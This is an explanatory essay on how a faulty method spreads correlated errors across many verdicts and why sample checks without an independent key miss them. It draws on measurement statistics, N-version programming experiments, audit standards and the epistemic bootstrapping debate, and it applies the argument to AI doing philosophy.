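# Why errors in method spread across many verdicts while verdict errors stay local

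## What counts as a method, a verdict and an error in each

A reasoner, human or artificial, can make a mistake on a single question, or it can use a faulty method and carry the fault into every answer it reaches that way. The faulty method seems likely to do more damage. Some people suspect that it is also harder to notice, so that checking a reasoner's answers one by one would give false reassurance.

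A tape measure shows the difference in easy numbers. Suppose a factory prints a tape 2% short, so that each marked centimetre covers only 0.98 of a true one. Someone takes it round a house and makes a hundred measurements, which average two metres. A two-metre wall comes out at about 204 cm. All hundred figures are too big by the same proportion, and together they overstate 200 metres of wall, shelf and window by about four metres. Now give the same person a sound tape and one moment of inattention, in which a shelf of 173 cm goes into the notebook as 178. Ninety-nine figures are right and one is 5 cm out. (On that particular shelf the slip does worse than the bad tape, which would have given 176.5.)

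A *verdict* is a reasoner's answer to one question, such as how long this shelf is. A *method* is a procedure, rule or habit of reasoning that the reasoner uses to reach many verdicts, such as laying the tape along an object and reading off the number. The short tape is a *method error*, a fault in the procedure that is present whenever anyone uses it. The misread shelf is a *verdict error*, a wrong answer to one question that does not come from a fault in the method.

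Method errors and verdict errors differ in their causes, which can't be identified from a wrong figure alone. If a person writes 178 instead of 173 because they have poor eyesight and regularly mistake a 3 for an 8, the entry comes from a method error, because the misreading will recur.

A method error also doesn't make every verdict false. For example, the short tape measures an 80 cm doorway as 81.6 cm. If the shop's label gives a sofa's width as 75 cm, the verdict "it fits" is correct despite the bad tape. If the sofa is 81 cm wide, the same faulty measurement leads to the same verdict, but the sofa gets stuck.

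Suppose someone checks the notebook by re-measuring five of the hundred items. This is a *spot check*, which examines a sample of verdicts, one at a time, to see whether they are right. If the only problem is the misread shelf, the five will include it one time in twenty, and measuring it again with the original tape is enough to catch the error. If the problem is the short tape, re-measuring with that tape will give the same five figures as the notebook, but an accurate tape from another factory will show a gap of 4 cm on the first two-metre wall. The accurate tape serves as an *independent key*, a way of telling whether a verdict is right that does not rely on the method under test.

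### The same pair in philosophy

Suppose a reasoner treats any unsettling consequence of a theory as a refutation of it. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, framing an innocent man to prevent a riot could sometimes be right, so the reasoner rejects utilitarianism. If insects can suffer, ordinary farming may cause suffering on a scale that is hard to think about, so the reasoner concludes that insects can't suffer. Some of these rejections may be right, but the rule is still a method error, because a true theory can also have unsettling consequences, and a reasoner following the rule would reject it.

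A milder version of the rule, which takes an unsettling consequence as a reason to look harder, would be fine. That version is a *heuristic*, a quick, often unconscious rule of thumb that is usually reliable but not always, and the error is to treat it as a proof.

A second reasoner weighs consequences carefully but gets one well-known thought experiment wrong. The question is whether fifty years of torture for one person is worse than a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. The reasoner pictures only a few billion people and therefore reaches the wrong answer. This is a verdict error, and it leaves the reasoner's opinions about lying, promises and punishment unchanged unless some of them rest on the answer about the dust specks. The verdicts that rest on a particular method or earlier verdict are its *dependents*, and a single verdict can have many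 of them.

The philosophical pair is harder to check than the tapes. A householder who doubts the tape can borrow another, but two philosophers who disagree about whether an unsettling consequence refutes a theory have no agreed way to settle the question. Each will probably judge it by the habits that are in dispute.

### The argument in four steps

The case for examining methods separately goes like this:

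1. A method has many dependents.
2. Its errors are therefore correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each were independent.
3. Spot checks rarely reveal them.
4. So methods need their own audit. A *method audit* is an examination of how a reasoner reaches its verdicts, as distinct from whether a given verdict is right.

Suppose one tape in forty leaves the factory with the misprint, and ignore every other source of error. A measurement with a new tape then has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong. If errors were independent, two measurements would both be wrong 1 time in 1,600. If the same tape is used for both, they are both wrong 1 time in 40, which is forty times as often.

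Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Correlation by itself helps a checker who has an independent key. A checker who re-measures five of the notebook's hundred figures with a sound second tape has a one in twenty chance of finding a lone misreading, but will always find the first tape's misprint, because it shows in every figure. (The checker may want two or three figures before blaming the tape instead of the person holding it.) Step 3 needs a further assumption, usually that the checker has no independent key and is re-measuring with the same tape. Another possible assumption is that the sample misses the cases in which the fault matters, as when every sofa in it is far narrower than the door. Both are claims about the checker or the sample, and both could be false even if the method's errors are perfectly correlated.

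Step 4 also has a gap. It depends on someone being able to examine a method in some way other than collecting more of its verdicts, but even identifying which method produced a verdict can be difficult.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, has worried about philosophical method in AI for more than a decade. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) wrote that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas "would likely cause astronomical (or beyond astronomical) waste". These include ideas about which beings matter morally, such as whether insects or learning algorithms do. Dai thinks one way to avoid this disaster is to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its reasoning works. The UK AI Security Institute has made a related argument about errors that AI systems share.

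Most of this four-step worry appears in Dai, though not laid out as steps. Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. A philosophical argument may not end after any fixed number of rounds of objection and reply, whereas a proof can end a mathematical one. Dai likens philosophy to an idealised computer that can go back and edit its earlier output. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops editing and what remains is correct, but an onlooker can't tell at any given moment whether another edit is coming. In terms of the tape measure example, philosophy has no independent key to check answers against, or at least none that anyone can recognise as one.

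Copying the human method into a machine doesn't avoid this problem. Dai splits philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state that changes how the thinker does both. Published philosophy gives a machine something to imitate when evaluating, but little to learn from about proposing, and it doesn't show the hidden state at all. So a trained model might agree with good philosophers for a long time and still eventually reach different conclusions. Without an explicit account of what the philosophers were doing, nobody would have a good way to know.

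A commenter on that essay suggested a practical substitute: build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, test them against each other and against held-out human reasoning, and gain confidence if they keep agreeing. Dai answered that this could easily miss an error nobody knew to test for, because the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problem that people haven't yet recognised. This supports step 3 directly, even if the checker's key is correct, because a sample of test questions can't be drawn from a category nobody has thought of. However, Dai only raises the possibility of such categories and doesn't estimate how often they turn up.

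Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compared AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Dai argued that hands were never going to be a very hard problem, because anyone can see a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can always take more photographs. Dai thinks philosophy has none of these advantages. In the discussion underneath, Dai added that almost nobody trusted AI with philosophy at that point. If systems seemed to improve more than they really had, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to talk those people out of that trust.

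The view is now more about relative speed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, interviewed Dai in 2026 about whether metaphilosophy needs solving before people can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. In a forum exchange that spring, Dai said there was reason to expect a lag because training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. Dai also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, if systems get better at producing plausible arguments faster than they get better at producing correct ones. In the same series of comments, Dai allows that the reverse could happen, since philosophy, unlike science, mostly doesn't have to wait for experiments.

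People more hopeful than Dai tend to accept that there is no answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought arguing for optimism, Bentham's Bulldog says the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Fin Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't reason morally as humans do, but observes that skills are much easier to train where uncontroversial right answers are plentiful, and that people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. Their agreement with Dai is some evidence for the point, though perhaps weaker than three separate opinions would be, since Moorhouse works at Forethought and conducted the interview with Dai.

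People disagree more about what follows from this. One proposal is to build AIs that are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from the people in charge of them, and then work through the philosophy with their help. Dai debated this with Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments on a companion essay, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). Dai objected that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that arrives before humans have made much progress on it probably won't help much. Shah didn't see why, and suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so machines may have more room to improve on them there than in technology, and the gap between philosophy and technology might shrink. Shah called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong, and Dai's side relies on intuition about as heavily.

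A more radical objection came from a reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), who doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. Dai replied that this was definitely a possibility and wished that more people would study it. If the reader is right, "method error" means something weaker in philosophy than in a workshop. The short tape is wrong because there is a true centimetre to compare it with, whereas a philosophical habit could be faulty only relative to what somebody wants from it. An auditor would have to settle what that is before starting.

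Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so giving them a list of approved verdicts won't be enough. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype called Pensatura, which aims to supply philosophical judgment fast enough to inform consequential decisions and for now handles questions about AI research. Pensatura sets out each argument's premises with an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and it uses the proof checker Lean on arguments that have a formal version. Lean can independently confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether the premises are true. Pensatura also keeps its finished work so that later inquiries can use, challenge and extend it. If it consistently weighs premises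 badly, those inquiries could inherit the resulting errors, although an auditor could at least read the stored arguments.

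## How one method error reaches many verdicts

A shared fault can change how mistakes are spread without changing their average number. Relying on one reasoner can therefore be very different from relying on another who makes the same number of mistakes on average.

Suppose two reasoners each answer a hundred questions. Reasoner A has sound methods but makes random slips, so each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. Reasoner B never slips, but there is a 10% chance that B picked up a faulty method, in which case each answer has a 50% chance of being wrong.

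A and B each get five verdicts wrong on average. For A this is 5% of a hundred, and for B it is a 10% chance of about fifty errors. Any single verdict of B's has a 5% chance of being wrong (10% times 50%), the same as any of A's. The average depends only on these individual chances, so it is the same whether or not the errors occur together.

The totals follow very different patterns. A typically gets about five wrong. It gets between one and ten wrong about 98% of the time, and has a perfect score about once in 170 attempts. B has a perfect score nine times in ten and otherwise gets about fifty wrong, so it almost never gets five wrong.

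Which reasoner is worse depends on what the verdicts are for. If each wrong verdict leaves a bad rivet in a bridge that can stand with ten bad rivets but not with thirty, A's bridge is safe and B's has a 10% chance of collapsing. If the hundred verdicts are steps in a single proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole, B is better, with a 90% chance of a sound proof compared with A's 0.6%. If each error costs the same small refund, a company that employs thousands of reasoners can ignore the difference, unless they all learned the faulty method from the same teacher.

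### Putting a number on it

The correlation between two verdicts' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each of B's verdicts scores 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the variance of that score (its average squared distance from its mean) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Any two of B's verdicts are both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. If their errors were independent, that probability would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The difference, 0.0225, is the covariance of the two scores, and dividing it by the variance gives ρ ≈ 0.47.

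We can also read ρ as the share of the uncertainty about any one of B's verdicts that comes from uncertainty about B's method. B's results vary because chance determines both which method B holds and, if that method is faulty, which questions it gets wrong. The method alone accounts for a variance of 0.0225, just under half of the total.

The next step is to see what happens to an average of many such verdicts. A statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University derives the formula by adding up the parts. A sum of n scores, each with variance σ², has a variance made of n separate variances plus n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average, whose variance is

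σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as n grows, while the first stays constant. For A, ρ is zero, so the proportion of wrong answers varies less as the number of questions grows. Its standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, falls from 2.2 percentage points over a hundred questions to 0.22 over ten thousand. For B, it falls only from 15.1 points to 15.0.

An average of m independent verdicts would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent verdicts:

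n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For B's hundred verdicts that comes to about 2.1. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

| Correlation ρ | 10 verdicts | 100 verdicts | 1,000 verdicts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.47 (reasoner B) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Verdicts with a correlation of 0.1 are never worth more than ten independent ones, however many there are. The first hundred are worth 9.2, and the next nine hundred add less than one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for sources with dependent errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

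For someone estimating the average error rate of reasoners like B, B's hundred verdicts carry about as much information as two independent ones. That person marks the hundred answers and finds that either none or about half are wrong, while the true average is 5%. The Carnegie Mellon lecture describes an average over answers like these as converging to a random limit, which for B is either zero or one half. The person could learn almost everything about this particular B by marking the same answers with an independent key, but they would have to test other Bs to learn how common the faulty method is.

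### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

Averaging repeated readings reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every reading the same way. Suppose the householder with the short tape measures the two-metre wall a hundred times, and an unsteady hand moves each reading by about a centimetre in either direction. Readings that are too high offset readings that are too low, so the average ends up within about a millimetre of 204.1 cm, which is what a perfectly steady hand would get with that tape. The average is still about four centimetres too high because the misprint raises every reading. Close agreement between batches of readings may well make the wrong answer more convincing.

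Whether to call this error a bias or a correlation depends on what is already known. Given a particular short tape, the 2% error is a constant bias, and the remaining errors are independent. If someone picks a tape without knowing whether it is misprinted, the misprint is a matter of chance and correlates all the readings taken with that tape.

Statisticians run into this when they build random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a random resampling of the same data. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* explains that the average has the same bias as any one tree, so averaging can only reduce the variance, and not below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between trees and σ² is the variance of a single tree. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) derives an exact result for a fixed dataset, which also includes a dependence term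 that remains however many trees there are.

Random forests address this by making the trees less alike. At each branch, a tree may choose from only a few of the available variables, picked at random, so the trees don't all rely on the same ones. The textbook chapter gives 0.05 or lower as a typical correlation between resampled trees. At 0.05, no number of trees can do better than twenty independent ones, and two hundred trees already match about eighteen. In the chapter's example with Californian house prices, the forest stops improving at about two hundred trees. The same arithmetic suggests that someone who doubts a reasoner's answer gains more from asking one colleague who thinks differently than from asking the same reasoner another thousand times. The colleague may also help correct the reasoner's bias, which repetition doesn't reduce.

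### Common-cause failure

Engineers who rely on backups worry about common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. A plant that needs one cooling pump may install two, assuming that both are unlikely to fail at once, but one flood, one batch of bad lubricant or one badly trained mechanic can disable both. Safety assessments of nuclear power plants have found that these failures are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable when needed.

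The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component together, and that the rest are independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail 1 time in 10,000. If β is 10%, a common cause disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000. Each pump also fails independently 9 times in 1,000, so both fail this way together about 0.08 times in 1,000. The total is about 1.08 in 1,000, nearly eleven times the estimate that assumes independence.

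Adding a third pump widens the gap between the two estimates. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three pumps would be one in a million, but under the beta-factor model it is about one in a thousand, because the common cause disables the third pump as well. For rare failures like these, β almost equals ρ, the correlation between the two pumps' failures, which is 0.099 here.

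The model is crude, since a real common cause might disable two pumps out of three. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use two more detailed models, alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter, which can treat partial failures separately. Reasoner B is cruder still, because all of B's failures share a single cause.

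### Twenty-seven programs with the same blind spots

A backup copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug, because it contains the same bug. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming to get around this. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. People usually estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that versions written independently would also fail independently.

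*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of the 28th program.

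The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, although the published failure rates imply less than one such input in the million if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared failures.

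Nobody had given these students a faulty method, and they weren't copying from each other. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there, or that common misconceptions are harder to remove by testing. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Correlated errors therefore don't prove that the reasoners share a teacher or a rule, because a hard question can also produce them.

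The result annoyed people who had worked on N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. Nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the programs were a class project written without proper development standards, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study of six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

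Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, a lower rate than in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong test. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, and a vote among them still fails. The UCLA study had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms in detail, which would leave less room for diversity.

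The strongest point in Knight and Leveson's favour is a replication. According to the reply, a NASA-led study of twenty programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used a development method close to UCLA's, had one of the critics on the team, and also rejected independence. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the arguments for independence were too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The critics could still have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults, because nobody had run the controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for one small program, and that claim has held up well. Programs written by AI coding agents have since shown the same pattern.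 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile problem to a range of agents and found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among AI-written programs gave less than half the gain that independence would allow.

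Voting can still help. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three versions failed about 4 times in 100,000, far less often than single versions did. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate roughly fortyfold.

### What the model takes for granted

Reasoner B's fifty errors rest on the assumptions that B uses the faulty method on every question and that the fault makes the answer wrong half the time.

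Both assumptions can easily be too strong. Suppose B uses the method on only one question in five, chosen at random, and the fault still spoils half of those answers. A faulty B then gets about ten answers wrong instead of fifty, the correlation drops from 0.47 to 0.09, and a hundred verdicts carry as much information as ten independent ones instead of two. The result would be the same if B used the method on every question and the fault spoiled one answer in ten, because only the product of the two fractions matters here. Knowing that a method is popular helps estimate only how often it is used, so anyone who claims that a method error will be widespread also needs to estimate how often the fault spoils an answer.

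The missile programs show how small the second fraction can be. Four of the 27 students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles. This holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can make the results differ. The assumption was in their code for all million inputs, yet it caused only 71 to 206 failures in each program and made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The forgotten 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of the code used the result differently.

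In the repetition with AI agents, the most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. When the triangle is long and flat, the circle through its corners is much too big, but even then the program gives the wrong answer only if the permitted radius falls between the radii of the two circles.

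## When checking a sample of verdicts misses a method error

The more answers a method error spoils, the more likely a checker is to run into one of them. Suppose a share q of a reasoner's verdicts is wrong, and a checker who examines a wrong verdict has a chance d of recognising that it is wrong. A single spot check finds an error only if the checker both draws a wrong verdict and recognises it, which has probability qd. The check finds nothing with probability 1 − qd. If the checker makes k independent checks, they all find nothing with probability (1 − qd)^k, so the chance of finding at least one error is

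1 − (1 − qd)^k.

Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals to test before declaring a herd free of a disease. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the formula, assuming that the sample is under about 10% of the population and that the test never flags a healthy animal. For verdicts, the second assumption means that the checker never marks a right answer wrong.

The table shows what twenty checks achieve in four cases, and how many checks would give a 95% chance of finding something.

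| Kind of error | Share wrong (q) | Chance of recognition (d) | Found in 20 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips, checker has an independent key | 5% | 0.8 | 56% | 74 |
| Widespread method error, checker has an independent key | 60% | 0.8 | over 99.99% | 5 |
| Widespread method error, checker shares the method | 60% | 0.02 | 21% | 249 |
| Method error in rare cases only, checker has an independent key | 0.6% | 0.8 | 9% | 623 |

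With a good key, twenty checks miss the widespread method error about twice in a million attempts, but they miss the scattered slips nearly half the time. Breadth alone therefore makes an error easier to find. A widespread error stays hidden when the checker lacks an independent key. For a given number of checks, the chance of missing an error depends only on the product qd, so a checker who shares the method has as much difficulty finding a fault in 60% of verdicts as a checker with the key would have finding a fault in 1.5% of them.

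Sergeant also gives a formula for how much a clean result should reassure a checker. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the reasoner had the widespread method error, and twenty checks find nothing. The chance falls to about one in four million for the checker with the key, but only to 8% for the checker who shares the method.

Even the 21% in the table is probably too high. The formula assumes that each wrong verdict gives a fresh 2% chance of noticing the fault, but a checker who misses an error once tends to miss it every time. Suppose one checker in forty has learned a sound method and recognises 80% of the errors, while the other thirty-nine recognise none. The average is still 2%, but the chance of finding the error is now 2.5%, and checking a thousand verdicts instead of twenty doesn't raise it. Adding a second checker with the same training may not help much either. Vets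 face a similar problem when they combine two diagnostic tests that tend to miss the same animals, and the sample-size function *epi.ssdetect* has a setting for the covariance between tests.

### Four ways sampling fails

Checking a sample of verdicts can miss a method error when the checker uses the same method, when the bias in each verdict is small compared with the noise, when the errors occur in rare cases outside the sample, or when nobody has an answer key to check the verdicts against.

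A shared method is easy to overlook because a reviewer who uses it can check carefully and still miss the errors it causes. For example, a philosopher might treat any unsettling consequence of a theory as a refutation of it. A colleague with the same habit reviews twenty of the rejected theories, finds an unsettling consequence in each, and agrees with all twenty rejections. An employer could try to measure d by planting verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many the colleague catches. This works for the kinds of error the employer knows about. But an employer who has never suspected the habit will plant slips and contradictions. The colleague will catch most of them, and the resulting estimate of d will be far too high for errors caused by the habit.

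A checker with a perfect key can also miss a bias that is small compared with the noise. Suppose a tape is short by 0.05%, so that it overstates a two-metre panel by a millimetre, while an unsteady hand moves each reading by about a centimetre in either direction. No single reading looks suspicious, so the checker has to average the differences between the readings and the true lengths. The average of n differences has a standard error (its typical distance from the true bias) of 1/√n centimetres. By the usual 5% test, the checker reports a bias if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the average to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true bias must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The bias is 0.1 centimetres, so 0.1 = 2.8/√n, and the checker needs 784 comparisons. With only twenty, the checker would report a bias about 7% of the time, compared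 with 5% for a perfect tape.

A bias this small may not matter for one panel, but it accumulates. If a builder adds up ten thousand of these measurements, the bias contributes ten metres to the total, while the random errors mostly cancel and contribute about one metre. Auditors guard against the same problem. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an audit sampling standard from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has them set a limit on the misstatement they will tolerate in a set of accounts, partly because many errors too small to matter individually can add up to one that does.

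When a method fails only in rare cases, a random sample will mostly consist of other cases. The last row of the table describes a method whose errors are confined to 1% of questions, but it gets 60% of those wrong. Twenty random checks find this fault 9% of the time. If the checker takes all twenty from that 1%, they are almost certain to find it.

Vets sometimes concentrate their testing on animals at higher risk. Suppose 2% of a country's cattle have a disease, and a tenth of the cattle live on farms that buy in livestock, where the disease is five times as common as elsewhere. By Sergeant's formulae, about 7% of the cattle on those farms and 1.4% of the others have the disease. With a test that detects 80% of cases, testing fifty animals chosen at random has a 55% chance of finding the disease, while testing fifty from the high-risk farms has a 95% chance. But the vet has to know which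 farms those are. Dai worries that in philosophy, a method might fail on kinds of problem that nobody yet recognises as a kind. Similarly, when auditors divide accounts into groups and sample one group, the FRC standard allows them to project the result only to that group. By the same rule, a reasoner's good record on easy questions is evidence only about easy questions.

If no key exists, nobody can estimate d. A checker who guesses that d is 0.8 will conclude that twenty clean checks clear the method, while one who guesses 0.02 will treat the same checks as very weak evidence. Both may be equally careful, but neither can plant a known error to test the guess.

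A bigger sample solves only some of these problems. The FRC standard separates sampling risk, the chance that checking everything by the same procedure would have led to a different conclusion, from non-sampling risk, which covers every other source of a wrong conclusion. Its examples of non-sampling risk include using an unsuitable procedure and failing to recognise a misstatement. More checks, or better-chosen ones, can reveal a small bias or a fault that affects only rare cases. They help little when the checker uses the same method or has no key, because the checker would make the same mistake even after examining every verdict.

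### Checking a gauge against itself

Philosophers have studied an extreme case of the shared method, called *bootstrapping*, in which someone concludes that a method is reliable after checking its results only against beliefs formed by that same method. In an example from Jonathan Vogel (2000), a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with that belief and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) describes her doing this for ten days, after which she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable.

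In the detection formula, d is zero. Roxanne gets her belief about the tank from the reading, so she can't recognise a wrong reading, and a broken gauge would get the same perfect record.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge and eyesight are both reliable, so reliabilism in its simplest form counts her belief about the tank as justified each day. The rest of her reasoning is ordinary logic, plus a generalisation from ten cases. Blaming the generalisation doesn't help much, because the same problem can arise without it. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then "prove" its reliability from a single reading.

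Stewart Cohen's version replaces the gauge with eyesight. Someone who doesn't know whether their colour vision works asks a friend to hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they conclude that it is red and that their colour vision worked that time. After enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that Cohen thinks the difficulty affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which people can learn things from a source before they know that it is reliable.

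One reply is to accept the result. Barnett notes James Van Cleve's argument that people may have to, because the alternative is to doubt nearly everything. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, finds this untenable. The person with the cards knows before starting that every card will count as a success, so the successes can't confirm their colour vision. The test would go just as well if red things always looked green to them. Cohen allows that the test could have gone differently, for example if a card's colour had seemed to keep changing, so an uneventful test provides a little evidence of reliability, but not enough to establish it.

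Titelbaum argues that bootstrapping fails because it is a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, Roxanne lacks justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that nothing she is going to do could justify her in thinking it unreliable. If bootstrapping worked, she would also know that she will end up justified in believing the gauge reliable if it is. Titelbaum compares her to a king who has heard a rumour that a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell tales of romantic conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The king can't learn from the performance whether the rumour is true, even if every tale happens to be. Titelbaum's general principle is that an investigation can't support a conclusion it had no chance of undermining.

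Others have tried to identify the faulty step. Vogel proposed that nobody can establish a rule's reliability by using that rule. Cohen objects that this would also forbid the belief that the card is red, because that belief comes from the rule and supports the conclusion. The theories Vogel meant to rescue would then lose their starting point. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a ban on feedback, under which a person can't use intermediate conclusions drawn from the original evidence to reach a conclusion that the evidence itself doesn't support. Cohen replies that someone could then know that a card looks red and is red without being allowed to conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one.

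Barnett defends, with some qualifications, the simpler explanation that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she trusts a gauge she has no reason to think reliable. On this view, her later circular reasoning adds no separate mistake. The explanation fits the gauge well but is harder to apply to eyesight, because people seem to need their senses to find out whether their senses are reliable.

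Cohen answers that no step is faulty, but that the exercise provides no new reason to trust one's colour vision. A person who is entitled to infer "it is red" from "it looks red" can do so in imagination before seeing any cards, and so conclude that if a card looks red, it is red. They then learn only the cards' colours from the test. Cohen admits that this seems like a trick, since it gives people a reason to trust their eyes without using them. Critics add that supposing a card looks red may not justify any conclusion about its colour, because the rule applies only to someone who sees the card.

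Someone who wants to test a method doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. Except for those who accept bootstrapping, philosophers largely agree that ten of the gauge's own readings shouldn't add to Roxanne's trust in it. They disagree mainly about how much she could have trusted it on the first morning. To test the gauge, she should check it against a dipstick. Titelbaum observes that philosophers have said very little about what makes such a check independent. This matters in practice, because a dipstick that the factory marked by copying the gauge would agree with it even if the gauge was wrong.

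### What disagreement shows without a key

Cohen's example of a card whose colour keeps changing suggests that a checker can detect an inconsistent method without an answer key, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, explains this with a shooting range. There are four teams of five people. Each team shares one rifle, and each person fires one shot. Team A's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but well away from it, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent. Team C's scatter widely around the bull's-eye, and Team D's scatter widely around a point away from it. Someone looking at the backs of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eyes aren't, can see that C and D are noisy but can't tell A from B.

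For measurements too, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. The original tape is 2% short, so its bias on a two-metre wall is about 4 cm. The unsteady hand adds about 1 cm of scatter, which makes the average squared error about 16 + 1 = 17 cm². Someone who compares the readings only with each other can measure the variance but not the bias, which accounts for about 16 of the 17.

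Disagreement between verdicts can be useful even when there is no answer key. Kahneman and colleagues point out that researchers can study how much doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what is wrong with the patient. They also cite a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to American judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. If the two judges had similar cases, the same admission rate would be right for both, so their distances from that rate must add up to at least 83 percentage points. The figures don't show which judge is further off, or whether both are too strict or too lenient.

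Disagreement between the judges therefore gives only a minimum for the amount of error. If both had admitted 5%, they could have been right, or they could have learned the same wrong rule from the same training course.

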